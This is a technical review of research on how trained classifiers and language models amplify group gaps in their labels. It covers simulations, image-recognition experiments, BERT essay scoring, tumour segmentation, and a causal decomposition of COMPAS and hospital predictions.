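In their most difficult case, an employer hiring for heavy physical work knows only the applicants' hair length. Hair length predicts strength only because both are related to sex. If strength is essential, the utility is fair and the best policy hires by hair length, even though a haircut could change an applicant's result. If strength is not essential, the closest fair utility compares each applicant's strength with the average for their sex. Knowing hair length then doesn't improve the decision, and the policy treats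 everyone alike. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the first policy unacceptable may not really consider strength essential. That seems too quick, because someone can think strength matters for the job and still object to judging it by hair. The employer needs a strength test, and Jørgensen and colleagues also conclude that a fair choice requires more data than the employer has.

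## Simulations and experiments with trained classifiers

The music course and the collider model show that training can reward an added gap, but their numbers were chosen to produce one. Ashurst and colleagues estimated how often this happens when the numbers are random. They used PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal models of decisions, to generate random six-node graphs that met their criterion for arbitrary losses. They drew each node's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate probabilities that add up to one. Of 1,000 such models, 20% had an ITV above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Of another 1,000 that met the stricter conditions for P-admissible losses, 16% did under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of nodes or the density of arrows made little difference.

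The theorems behind these criteria don't show how common the incentive is. The simulation suggests that it is fairly common among random models and so doesn't require finely tuned numbers. But the two percentages describe different sets of graphs, so they don't show that squared error is almost as risky as zero-one loss. The second set excludes many graphs in which squared error cannot create an incentive, such as the hiring test's graph.

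The simulation's figure of one fifth also depends on how one draws the probabilities, so it doesn't show that a fifth of real prediction tasks have the incentive. For example, suppose we use the graph of the hiring test under zero-one loss, and draw each group's share of mathematicians and each degree's pass rate uniformly between 0 and 1. In half of the draws, the two pass rates fall on opposite sides of 50%, so the optimal predictor passes people with one degree and fails those with the other. ITV exceeds 0.01 in about 47% of all draws. If the pass rates instead range between 0 and 0.5, the optimal predictor fails everybody and ITV is never positive. Many real tasks, such as predicting a rare disease, are more like the second case.

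The simulation is also about optimal predictors, not the models that developers obtain by training on finite data. For those we need experiments.

### Gender in photographs

Researchers measured amplification in trained models several years before Ashurst and colleagues analysed the incentives behind it. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used about 60,000 photographs from imSitu, whose labels give the activity in each picture and who or what takes part in it. Their model predicted the activity and the gender of the person doing it together, so each prediction could inform the other. For each of 212 activities, they compared the share of the gender more common in the training labels with that gender's share in the model's predictions for new pictures.

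Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the labels and 84% in the predictions. Averaged over all activities, the more common gender's share rose by 5 percentage points, although it rose in fewer than half of them. In activities where one gender made up at least 70% of the people, the average rise was 7.2 points.

This measure is based on the distribution of gender within an activity, whereas ITV is based on how often the model predicts the activity for each gender. It also uses the model's own gender predictions, so errors in them can raise the measure even if every activity prediction is right.

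An optimal predictor under zero-one loss could also have shown the effect. If a picture shows somebody cooking but their gender is unclear, "woman" is the more accurate guess. For this alone to raise women's share from 67% to 84%, the person's gender would have to be unclear in about half of the cooking pictures. That seems high for pictures that human annotators could label, so the model probably also failed to use information in the pictures.

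Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for COCO, a second set of photographs, labelled with everyday objects. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with a keyboard in the labels and 83% in the predictions. The error was in the gender predictions, since the model classified 78% of the people who were actually pictured with a keyboard as men. It predicted keyboards too rarely for men, in 0.20% of their pictures compared with 0.32% in the labels.

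In COCO, the model classified 75.6% of people as men, compared with 71.2% in the labels. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the threshold for "man" until the two shares matched, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021 by constraining the gender ratio of each object's predictions. Picking the more likely gender for each picture overpredicts the more common one, as rounding did in the hiring test, so an optimal predictor under zero-one loss would have shown some of this amplification too. Badly calibrated scores could also have contributed, and changing the threshold would correct for both.

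The older measure can also get the direction of an association wrong. In COCO, men make up 56% of the people pictured with ovens but about 71% of people overall, so ovens are associated with women. The measure counts ovens as associated with men because 56% is more than half. When the model exaggerated the association with women, the measure therefore showed a 0.10 reduction in bias.

### A metric close to ITV

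To fix these problems, Wang and Russakovsky measure the two directions separately. Their attribute-to-task metric asks whether a person's group affects the predicted label, and their task-to-attribute metric asks whether the label affects the predicted group. For the first, they calculate for each group a and label t

Δ = P(model predicts t | a) − P(label is t | a)

They keep the sign of Δ if t is more common in group a than it would be under independence, and reverse it otherwise, so that positive values mean amplification. They then average over groups and labels.

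With two groups and a yes-or-no label, the attribute-to-task metric is half of the difference between the gap in the predictions and the gap in the labels, both measured in the direction of the label gap. It is therefore half of ITV as long as the gap keeps its direction, and negative if the gap reverses. In the earlier example, where a 20-point advantage for men became a 20-point advantage for women, ITV was zero but this metric would be −0.2, which is more informative.

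The metric has a different limitation. It misses any gap that the predictor adds when the labels have none, because no group then has a more common label to exaggerate and the added gap cancels out of the average. The music course, whose labels are perfectly fair, would score zero even though the optimal predictor has an ITV of 0.04 or 0.05.

Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on COCO five times to recognise 66 objects and gender. Amplification from gender to objects averaged 0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017, while amplification from objects to gender was 0.027. When they masked the people in the pictures, gender-to-object amplification fell to −0.005 and object-to-gender amplification rose to 0.049, since the network had to predict gender from the objects.

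The average ITV for object recognition in this experiment was indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that object recognition never adds a gap, because most objects appear in few pictures, which keeps the gaps small, and increases for some objects could offset decreases for others. Wang and Russakovsky also set each threshold so that the number of predicted positives matched the number of positive labels, which limits the effect of rounding.

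### Balanced labels that still reveal gender

The obvious way to prevent amplification is to balance the data so that the labels have no gap. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) removed pictures from COCO and imSitu until each object or activity appeared with nearly equal numbers of men and women. They measured leakage, meaning how accurately a second network can guess a person's gender from the labels or from the trained model's output, where chance is 50%. Because a model that makes mistakes may reveal less about gender than the correct labels do, they compared its leakage with that of labels randomly changed to be only as accurate as the model.

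| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | From labels with random errors | From model's output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels but left amplification as large as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on unlabelled features. For example, a dataset may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children may appear in many of the cooking pictures and more often with women than with men. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women. Ashurst and colleagues cite this mechanism as an example of ITV.

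Leakage differs from ITV, however, because the second network received the model's predictions as numerical scores but the labels only as yes or no, and scores can carry much more information. In the hiring test, guessing gender from the test results is right 50.6% of the time, while guessing it from the squared-error predictor's scores of 0.51 and 0.49 is right 80% of the time. By this measure the predictor amplifies bias by about 29 points, yet its ITV is zero. Leakage is closer to introduced mutual information, which is also large for that predictor.

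An optimal predictor would reveal gender too, because a picture's setting helps to identify the objects in it and also differs between pictures of men and pictures of women. Even after Wang and colleagues covered people with black boxes in COCO, the second network correctly predicted gender from the model's output 64% of the time.

A difference in mean scores between men and women would be harder to explain by optimality. Most photographs of people reveal gender, so the model in effect receives the protected attribute as an input. If it minimised cross-entropy perfectly, its mean score for cooking within each gender would match the share of that gender who are cooking. With balanced labels, a higher mean score for women would suggest that the model had not reached the optimum. Checking this requires comparing mean scores, because leakage does not distinguish this case from harmless differences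 in individual scores.

Wang and colleagues removed much of the leakage with little loss in performance. They trained the network against an adversary that was trained to predict gender from the network's internal representation, which reduced amplification on COCO from 9.9 to 4.6 points. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of objects it finds with the share of its findings that are correct, fell by 1.2 points from about 54. Most of the extra information about gender therefore contributed little to performance, although even a slight contribution can be enough for training to favor it.

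### Dataset bias under control

Photographs of people make it hard to tell how much an optimal predictor would amplify, because nobody knows how much information the pictures contain. A simple statistical model makes the calculation possible. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, consider two classes whose features are independent and normally distributed, with means that lie D standard deviations apart. If a share p of cases belongs to class 1, the most accurate classifier predicts class 1 too often by

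B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the classes are equally common, B is zero. If p is 0.75 and D is only 0.5, the classifier predicts class 1 about 99% of the time, because the features rarely provide enough evidence to overcome the higher prior probability.

This formula concerns classes and doesn't involve a protected attribute. But ITV is the difference between the two groups' values of B, as long as the gap keeps its direction. We can therefore use the formula to interpret the experiments in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022), which controlled the relationship between group and label.

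Hall and colleagues turned standard image datasets into binary classification tasks by randomly making half of the object categories positive and half negative. They created two groups by inverting some of the images, more often those from negative categories than those from positive ones. Inversion thus served as a protected attribute that is easy to see, has no causal connection with the object, and is as strongly associated with the label as the experimenters choose. They trained deep networks with cross-entropy loss and applied Wang and Russakovsky's attribute-to-task metric to the networks' binary predictions.

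Amplification was zero when the labels had no gap, grew as the gap widened, and shrank again as the gap approached its maximum of 1. The zero at the start tells us little, because the metric cannot be anything else when the labels have no gap. The rest of the curve is about what an optimal predictor would produce. Suppose that the objects can be told apart with D = 2, which allows 84% accuracy when group gives no information. Since the group is visible, the best classifier uses a different cut-off for each, and Leino and colleagues' formula gives these values:

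| Gap in labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in optimal predictions | 0.233 | 0.461 | 0.679 | 0.876 | 0.955 | 1 |
| ITV | 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.079 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0 |

The calculation also explains why amplification peaked at a smaller label gap for CIFAR-100, whose small colour photographs are hard to classify, than for Fashion MNIST, which consists of simple pictures of clothes. In the formula, halving D, which makes the classes harder to distinguish, moves the peak from a label gap of about 0.7 to about 0.55.

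In another experiment, Hall and colleagues overlaid two photographs, one determining the label and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group picture was faint, the networks reduced the gap. Once it was more visible than the label picture, amplification rose and became positive. An optimal predictor would behave similarly. If the group picture is invisible, the predictor treats cases with the same label alike in both groups, which satisfies separation and rules out positive ITV. If only the group picture is visible, it predicts each group's more common label for all its members, and the gap becomes 1.

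### Capacity, data and training time

Hall and colleagues also report results that an optimal predictor would not produce. They varied the depth and width of their networks on CIFAR-100, as well as the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and increased as capacity rose or fell from there. A small network extracts less information about the object, which has the same effect as a smaller D, so even the best small network would rely heavily on the group. But accuracy kept improving as the networks became deeper and wider. An optimal predictor with better information about the object would amplify less, so the increase among the largest networks must have come from how they learned.

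Hall and colleagues suggest that using the group makes large networks overconfident. They tested this by comparing amplification with calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The two rose together among large networks, but among small ones amplification fell as calibration error grew, so overconfidence is at best part of the explanation.

Amplification also varied with the size of the training set, first rising and then falling as Hall and colleagues reduced it from 50,000 pictures to 5,000. They attribute the fall to overfitting, since a network that memorises a few examples may not learn the association between group and label well enough to exaggerate it. Random errors also shrink gaps. If a model reproduced a 40-point gap exactly, reversing 10% of its predictions at random would reduce the gap to 32 points. Limited data can therefore hide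 an incentive, and it can also produce a gap when there is no incentive.

Amplification was greatest early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures with their group's common label, and only later on the others. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that inversion was the label and the object determined the group, early training reduced the gap instead. The networks seem to learn the easier signal first. Because the amplification mostly went away with further training, neither early result is strong evidence about what the loss rewards.

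Tuning for accuracy may not minimise the added gap. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052. A developer who wants the smaller gap would need to know which group each person belongs to and might have to give up some accuracy.

Later theory supports the finding that a shared model can perform worse for one group than the data require. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) summarises *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), which studies ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. According to this summary, training one such model on two groups together can produce a larger difference in expected loss between them than training a separate model for each. The difference is in losses rather than average predictions, so it need not imply positive ITV. An optimal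 shared model that receives the group as an input would match the separate models, so the extra gap comes from restrictions on the model or from limited data.

### How weak features can tilt a model

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent gives too much weight to weakly informative features when there is too little data. They simulated two equally common classes, with one strong feature pointing to each class and up to several hundred weak, noisy features all pointing to class 1. The optimal classifier gives each weak feature a small weight and predicts both classes equally often. Logistic regression trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples made these weights too large, so it predicted class 1 too often.

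The excess shrank as the training set grew. It appeared only with features that were weak enough that the model gave too much weight to them, but not so noisy that it learned to ignore them. The optimal classifier in this simulation has no excess, so the excess came entirely from limited data and the training method.

For the same reason, Leino and colleagues could reduce the excess without losing accuracy by removing weak features with disproportionate influence. This removed 95% of the excess in a network that predicted whether annotators had called a celebrity's photograph "attractive". By contrast, removing the excess from an optimal classifier would make its predictions less accurate.

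They also report amplification in four ordinary datasets that roughly fit the assumptions of their formula, and treat it as the unavoidable kind. This is doubtful for the drug consumption dataset, because the classifier did worse there than an optimal one could. It was right 75.6% of the time, while predicting the more common class for everybody would have been right 78% of the time.

Overrating weak features adds to the gap between groups only if it affects the groups differently. If a model overpredicts loan defaults by 5 points for both men and women, ITV is zero. But if the weak features are words that appear mostly in women's applications, the model would overpredict defaults mainly for women.

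### Why a minority may come last

Bachoc and colleagues explain why training can neglect a small group for a long time. They write the training loss as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ is the majority's contribution and L₀ is the minority's. Training ends near a critical point, a parameter setting where the slope of the loss is zero. They call a critical point of L₁ a stereotypical predictor, because it ignores the minority, and a critical point of L a representative predictor.

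Their main theorem assumes that the slope and curvature of the minority's L₀ never exceed a small number τ, while the majority's L₁ has a curvature of at least δ wherever its slope is near zero. If τ is small enough compared with δ, and the curvatures change smoothly, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one representative partner, at a distance of at most 4τ/δ. Roughly, the partner is close because the majority's slope is zero at the stereotypical predictor, leaving only the minority's slope of at most τ. If the majority's slope changes at a rate of at least δ as the parameters move, moving them by about τ/δ is enough to cancel the minority's slope.

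The paper also shows that reducing L can conflict with reducing L₁ only within 2τ/δ of a stereotypical predictor. Everywhere else, a small step that improves the whole model also improves it for the majority. Training may therefore fit the majority first and begin to correct for the minority only when the slope is tiny and progress is slow. If training passes through a stereotypical predictor, reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its value there takes at least ln(1/ε)/Λ units of time, where Λ is the greatest curvature of L. In the paper's simplest example, with a typical learning rate of 0.01, reducing the distance to 1% takes about 460 steps.

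That example also shows that longer training may not help the minority. The model has a single parameter, whose best value is 0 for the majority and c for the minority. If the minority's loss has a hundredth of the majority's weight, the combined loss is lowest at about 0.01c, so even a fully trained model would fit the minority almost as badly as before. Longer training helps only if the model is flexible enough to fit both groups at once, as a large neural network may be.

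Bachoc and colleagues tested such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. They kept 50 pictures from one category and 5,000 from each of the others. In ResNet-18, a standard network, accuracy on the rare category stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data and took nearly four times as long as overall accuracy to reach 90%. The ratio was 5.5 for the smallest network and about 2.5 for the largest. There was no delay when the rare category kept 80% of its pictures. An optimal predictor would not neglect the rare category here, since the pictures show clearly what they depict. The delay came from optimisation, and a developer who stopped training as soon as overall accuracy looked good would have missed it.

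They also trained a network on the Adult income records, with high-income women, 3% of the data, as the minority. The network took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy on this group as on the whole data set. If training stopped early, the network would predict a high income for too few women, which would probably widen the gap between men and women. But an optimal predictor might do this as well. If 30% of the women with a certain job and education have high incomes, predicting "low" for all of them is the most accurate choice. The 90% is accuracy on the training data, so a network may reach it partly by memorising individual women, which would bring it no closer to the optimal predictor for new cases.

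### Scoring English-language learners

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measured both label and prediction gaps in a realistic task. Human raters had given scores from 0 to 2 to short written answers by Californian eighth-graders in a state science test. For each of five test items with about 200,000 answers, they trained a language model, BERT, to predict the score from the text. They then compared the share of top scores between English-language learners and other students, in both the human scores and the predictions. The increase in this gap from human scores to predictions is ITV, since the gap kept its direction.

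They trained on only 1% of the training data, or about 1,400 answers per item, because many real items have few answers. That left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by language learners. In some versions they added 20 more, either real or synthetic. The synthetic answers combined the content of other students' top-scoring answers with the writing style of language learners. The table gives the increase in the gap, averaged over ten training runs.

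| Test item | No added answers | 20 real answers added | 20 synthetic answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 | −0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0088 | 0.0097 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0034 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0170 | 0.0170 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0131 | 0.0050 |

Without added answers, the model widened the gap on all five items, by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. Each increase was statistically significant but small in absolute terms, at about one student in a hundred.

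Wang, Wu and colleagues blame the shortage of examples. Each group influences the training loss in proportion to its size, so the model learns what a good answer looks like mainly from native and fluent speakers. This explains why a model might be slow to learn about language learners, but not why it would still underrate them with enough data. Adding real answers clearly reduced the average increase on the first item, helped less on the second and third, and hardly changed it or made it worse on the other two. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

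An optimal predictor could also have widened the gap. The model does not receive language status, but a simple classifier can detect it fairly well from differences in style among answers with the same score. Top scores are rarer among language learners, so choosing the likeliest score for each answer would tend to underpredict top scores more for that group, as in Leino and colleagues' formula. Training on all of the roughly 140,000 answers set aside for each item would help show whether the shortage of data was responsible.

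### Age and breast tumours

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline tumours in breast scans. They trained the models on equal numbers of patients aged 40 or under, between 40 and 55, and 55 or over, and scored each outline from 0 (no overlap with an expert outline) to 1 (a perfect match). A model trained on the expert outlines scored 0.770 for the oldest group and 0.730 for the youngest. Training instead on another program's outlines, which were already worse for younger patients, widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.066.

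Parikh and colleagues call this 66% increase bias amplification, but it compares two trained models rather than a model with its labels. Some of the increase may come from the model reproducing flaws in the machine-made outlines. A closer comparison is the share of outlines with an overlap above 0.8, which was higher for the oldest patients than for the youngest by 8.9 percentage points in the machine-made labels and by 11.5 points in the predictions of the model trained on them. But the youngest group's share also rose from 70% to 79% of the oldest group's, so in relative terms the model was more equal than its labels. Even this comparison is rough, because the label figures cover all patients and the model figures cover only the balanced sample.

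The measured gap also seems unstable. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the experts' outlines for older patients with machine-made ones wherever the machine-made ones were good. The gap rose from 0.040 to 0.057, and they concluded that the change had no meaningful effect. If they dismiss an increase of 0.017, they can hardly treat one of 0.026 as direct evidence of amplification.

These are gaps in prediction quality, so they are not ITV, and an optimal model might have them too. The youngest patients' tumours were on average 66% larger than the oldest patients' and varied more in size. Giving every age group the same mix of easy and hard cases left a gap of 0.036. If younger patients' scans are harder to read, training on perfect labels would not remove the gap.

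### Language models and their training text

Claims that language models amplify bias are common, but few can be compared with the results above. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, write that studies typically find stronger effects in models' output than in their training data or the people who wrote it. Comparing a model with its training data is different from comparing it with people, because a model can accurately reproduce its training text and still show a stronger bias than the volunteers in a psychology experiment, if the text is more biased than the volunteers.

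Wang and Russakovsky show that measured amplification depends heavily on the baseline. They had a version of BERT fill in blanks in sentences, and measured how the pronoun "he" or "she" affected the predicted occupation and how the occupation affected the predicted pronoun. They then compared the same predictions with three baselines, using positive numbers to indicate amplification.

| Baseline | Pronoun to occupation | Occupation to pronoun |
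|---|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.008 | 0.137 |
| English Wikipedia | −0.0002 | 0.037 |
| US employment statistics | −0.009 | −0.125 |

Wikipedia is the closest of these to a set of labels, because it was part of the model's training text. Compared with Wikipedia, the model did not measurably amplify the effect of pronouns on occupations, but it somewhat exaggerated the effect of occupations on pronouns. The first result is expected, because an optimal language model given the pronoun would reproduce the frequencies of its training text on average. The second could be due to imperfect training, to differences between the test sentences and those in Wikipedia, or to Wikipedia being only part of the training text.

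*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) also compares a medical language model's predictions with text frequencies, but it counts a difference between groups as amplification only if it runs in the opposite direction from the difference in the clinical notes. By that definition, doubling an association already in the notes is not amplification, but reversing a slight association without changing its size is. ITV is positive in the first case, indicating amplification, and zero in the second.

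## Evidence from court, hospital and census data

Courts, hospitals and employers often turn a risk score into a yes-or-no decision. If the decisions differ more between groups than the recorded outcomes do, an investigator will want to know how much of the gap was already in the records and how much came from rounding the score. Plecko and Bareinboim's paper, which also contains the example of the company that hires every man and no woman, gives a method for dividing the gap this way along each causal path.

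### Splitting a gap into inherited and added parts

Their method uses the margin complement, M, which is the change in a person's score when a threshold rounds it to 0 or 1. If S is the score and t the threshold, then

M = Ŷ − S, where Ŷ is 1 if S ≥ t and 0 otherwise

In the company's data, the margin complement is 0.49 for men and −0.49 for women. The difference, 0.98, is the 98 percentage points that rounding adds.

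The prediction Ŷ equals S + M for everyone, in both actual and hypothetical circumstances, so A's effect on Ŷ along any path is its effect on S plus its effect on M.

To separate the paths, Plecko and Bareinboim assume a general-purpose graph called the standard fairness model. Apart from A and Y, its recorded variables are either mediators, which A may influence, or confounders, which may be associated with A but are not effects of it. The gap between a baseline group and a comparison group then has three parts:

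1. Change A for the baseline group but keep its members' mediators as they were. The change in their average outcome is the direct effect.
2. Let the mediators change too. The further change is the indirect effect.
3. Compare the result with the actual comparison group. The remaining difference is the spurious effect, which comes from the groups' different confounders.

These add up to the whole gap. (Plecko and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious effects with the opposite sign and subtract them.)

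They prove that A has the same effect on the score as on the label along each path, given two assumptions. The first is that the score minimises expected squared error using A, all the mediators and all the confounders. The second is that no unrecorded variable influences both the mediators and the label, or links A to either of them. Each person's score is then the mean label for people with their characteristics, so changing those characteristics changes both by the same amount. A therefore has the same total effect on the labels as on an optimal score that receives A, and any effect that the predictions add must come from rounding.

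Each of the earlier examples of added path effects breaks an assumption. In the music course, unrecorded aptitude influences both tests, and in the degrees example, sex is not an input to the model.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a company's applicants are men (A = 1) and half are women (A = 0). Their experience, W, is a random number between 0 and 1, plus 0.1 for men. In past hiring rounds, an applicant's chance of getting the job was

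0.1 + 0.05A + 0.5W

which averages 35% for women and 45% for men. A new model scores each applicant by this chance, and the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5. A woman then needs experience of 0.8 and a man needs 0.7, so the company hires 20% of women and 40% of men. If women kept their own experience but had to meet only the men's requirement, it would hire 30% of them.

| Percentage points | Direct effect | Effect through experience | Total gap |
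|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the labels | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Added by rounding | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Predictions | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In Plecko and Bareinboim's version, W records whether the applicant has a PhD, which 50% of women and 60% of men do. Applicants with a PhD score at least 0.6 and those without score at most 0.15, so the company would hire exactly the people with PhDs, and the gap would be 10 points, as in the labels. Plecko and Bareinboim mistakenly derive the same 20-point gap and conclude that rounding always amplifies both effects. Their formula is right only if W varies continuously, as experience does here. The published version of the paper repeats the preprint's error.

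In the PhD version, rounding removes the direct effect of 5 points and adds 5 points to the effect through the degree. ITV is therefore zero, even though the predictor has changed who benefits and why.

Plecko and Bareinboim also consider separate thresholds for each group. They say that these alter only the direct effect, which is true if only the baseline group's threshold changes. In the experience example, lowering women's threshold to 0.4 would close the gap, because a direct effect of 10 points in women's favour would offset the indirect effect of 10 points in men's favour through experience. Changing men's threshold can alter the indirect effect as well. If it rose above 0.7, the highest score any man can have, the company would hire no men and the indirect effect would disappear.

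### Weak and strong business necessity

Plecko and Bareinboim point out that a business necessity defence could cover the difference in the labels without covering what rounding adds to it. They propose three standards for a causal path:

- If business necessity does not cover the path, neither the score nor rounding may contribute an effect.
- Under weak business necessity, the score must have the same effect as the label, and rounding may not add to it or subtract from it.
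- Under strong business necessity, the score must have the same effect as the label, but rounding may change it by any amount.

If a court accepts that the company needs experienced staff, the strong standard would permit the full 10-point effect through experience, while the weak standard would permit only the 5 points in the labels. The direct effect would be unlawful under either standard.

The distinction is a proposal, not existing law, but it fits how US courts already reason about causes. Plečko and Bareinboim note that plaintiffs often have to show a strong causal connection between a particular practice and a statistical disparity, citing a 2015 Supreme Court housing case. Using a cut-off is one such practice, and the effect on the margin complement measures how much it contributes to the disparity.

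However, weak necessity rules out rounding that shrinks a gap as well as rounding that widens one. In the Berkeley variant where the optimal predictor rejects everybody, rounding removes a 4-point gap and so violates the standard. A regulator who only wanted to prevent amplification would need a one-sided rule.

The paper's audit procedure also mistakenly compares the score's effect with the prediction's, instead of the label's, when it tests for strong necessity. The score's and prediction's effects are equal only if rounding adds nothing, so the procedure as printed would apply the weak standard to everyone.

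### COMPAS predictions in Florida

COMPAS is the only one of the paper's three cases that uses predictions from a tool already in use. In *COMPAS Analysis*, Plecko and Bareinboim examine its predictions for defendants in Broward County, Florida, using the data behind ProPublica's investigation. They compare white defendants with everyone else, treating age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge as mediators.

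| Percentage points | Gap | Direct effect of race | Through criminal record | Through age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending within two years | 8.6 | 1.5 ± 1.8 | 4 ± 0.8 | 3 ± 1.4 |
| COMPAS prediction | 16.9 | 5.5 ± 1.75 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 1.5 |

In the records, 39.4% of white defendants and 48.0% of other defendants reoffended, while COMPAS predicted that 34.8% and 51.7% would. The gap between the groups nearly doubled, from 8.6 points in the records to 16.9 in the predictions, so ITV is about 0.083. The direct effect of race was about 4 points larger in the predictions than in the records, and the effect through criminal record was 3.5 points larger.

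Plecko and Bareinboim emphasise that the direct effect is statistically significant for the predictions but not for reoffending. This is weak evidence by itself, because the estimate for reoffending, 1.5 ± 1.8 points, is compatible with a true effect of 3 points. The 4-point increase in the direct effect from reoffending to the predictions is more convincing. If the ranges are 95% confidence intervals and the errors are independent, the range for the increase is about ± 2.5 points, which excludes zero.

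A direct effect of race is any effect that the recorded variables do not explain, so finding one does not show that COMPAS received race as an input. *Mind the Gap* lists race among the inputs, but the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race. The questionnaire does cover topics missing from this analysis, such as personality, and a racial difference in those answers would count as part of the direct effect.

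The gap could come from a mistake by the tool's developers or from an incentive created by accurate prediction, because COMPAS may not be an optimal predictor of these records. For scores that are not optimal, Plecko and Bareinboim add a third part to their decomposition, the difference between the effects of the score in use and those of the best possible score. The COMPAS figures above cover only the final yes-or-no predictions, so they do not separate this part from the effect of rounding.

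A rough calculation suggests that rounding could account for the whole increase. The published rates imply that COMPAS correctly classified 67% of white defendants and 65% of the others. In Leino and colleagues' model of two normally distributed classes, its error rates in both groups correspond to classes about 0.77 standard deviations apart. At that separation, the most accurate yes-or-no predictor with access to race would flag 27% of white defendants and 46% of the others, a gap of 18 points. COMPAS flagged more people than this in both groups, and its developers may have had an objective other than accuracy, so the calculation does not establish the cause. Still, one should expect rounding such an uninformative score to roughly double the gap in the labels.

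Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 23.5% of white defendants and 37.7% of non-white defendants. Plecko and Bareinboim attribute 6.8 ± 2 percentage points of this difference to a direct effect of race, 5 ± 1.3 to criminal record and 3 ± 2 to age and sex. This breakdown is less reliable than the one for all defendants because race, age and criminal record may all influence reoffending, and selecting people by an outcome creates new associations among its causes (collider bias).

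They conclude that there is prima facie evidence of discrimination that violates the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. This conclusion is too strong, because US courts require proof of a discriminatory purpose under that clause, and an unexplained statistical difference does not show anyone's purpose.

The labels may also be inaccurate, because the records include only the offending that the authorities detect. Suppose half of each group really reoffended, but the authorities recorded 79% of white reoffenders and 96% of the others. The records would show the same rates as they do now. The decomposition would still classify the 8.6-point gap as inherited from the outcome, even though all of it would have come from enforcement. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study when a recorded proxy can support conclusions about fairness with respect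 to the outcome people care about. They propose causal criteria for telling biased proxies from unbiased ones. These criteria depend on how the records were produced, which cannot be determined from the records alone.

*Mind the Gap* reuses the COMPAS data in an imagined court case, where a judge has accepted the indirect and spurious effects as business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim find that rounding contributes substantially along all three paths. The indirect effect does not concern them because it is "lower" for the prediction than for reoffending. But by their definitions both values should be negative here, so the lower one is larger in size. That would agree with the 7.5 and 4 points in the table, and would violate their requirement that the two effects be equal.

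### Intensive care in Boston

For the hospital and census data, Plecko and Bareinboim built the predictors themselves and imagined how an institution might use them. The results therefore show what a model trained on real records would do, not what happened to any patient or employee.

The hospital data come from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days. In the scenario, the half of patients with the highest predicted risk remain in the most acute unit.

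Along the direct path, the label and rounding both favoured white patients. A Black patient would therefore be less likely to stay in the unit than a white patient with the same recorded condition, and rounding would widen the difference.

The paper says that the indirect and spurious effects give Black patients more access, opposite to the direct effect. But it reports both as negative, and under its definitions a negative value favours the comparison group, here white patients. In the census analysis, the paper correctly interprets a negative indirect effect as favouring the comparison group, men. If the reported signs follow the definitions, all three effects favoured white patients in the hospital data.

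The hospital's threshold is not one half, which affects what "added by rounding" means. Suppose risks are spread evenly between 0% and 20% in one group and between 2% and 22% in another group of equal size, so that average risk differs by 2 points. If the hospital keeps the riskier half of all patients, the cut-off is 11%, and it keeps 45% of the first group and 55% of the second. Rounding has added 8 points to the gap, but minimizing zero-one loss would not produce this result, because the most accurate yes-or-no prediction for every patient is "no". The added gap comes from rationing beds by rank, so changing the training loss would not help a hospital that still had room for only half its patients.

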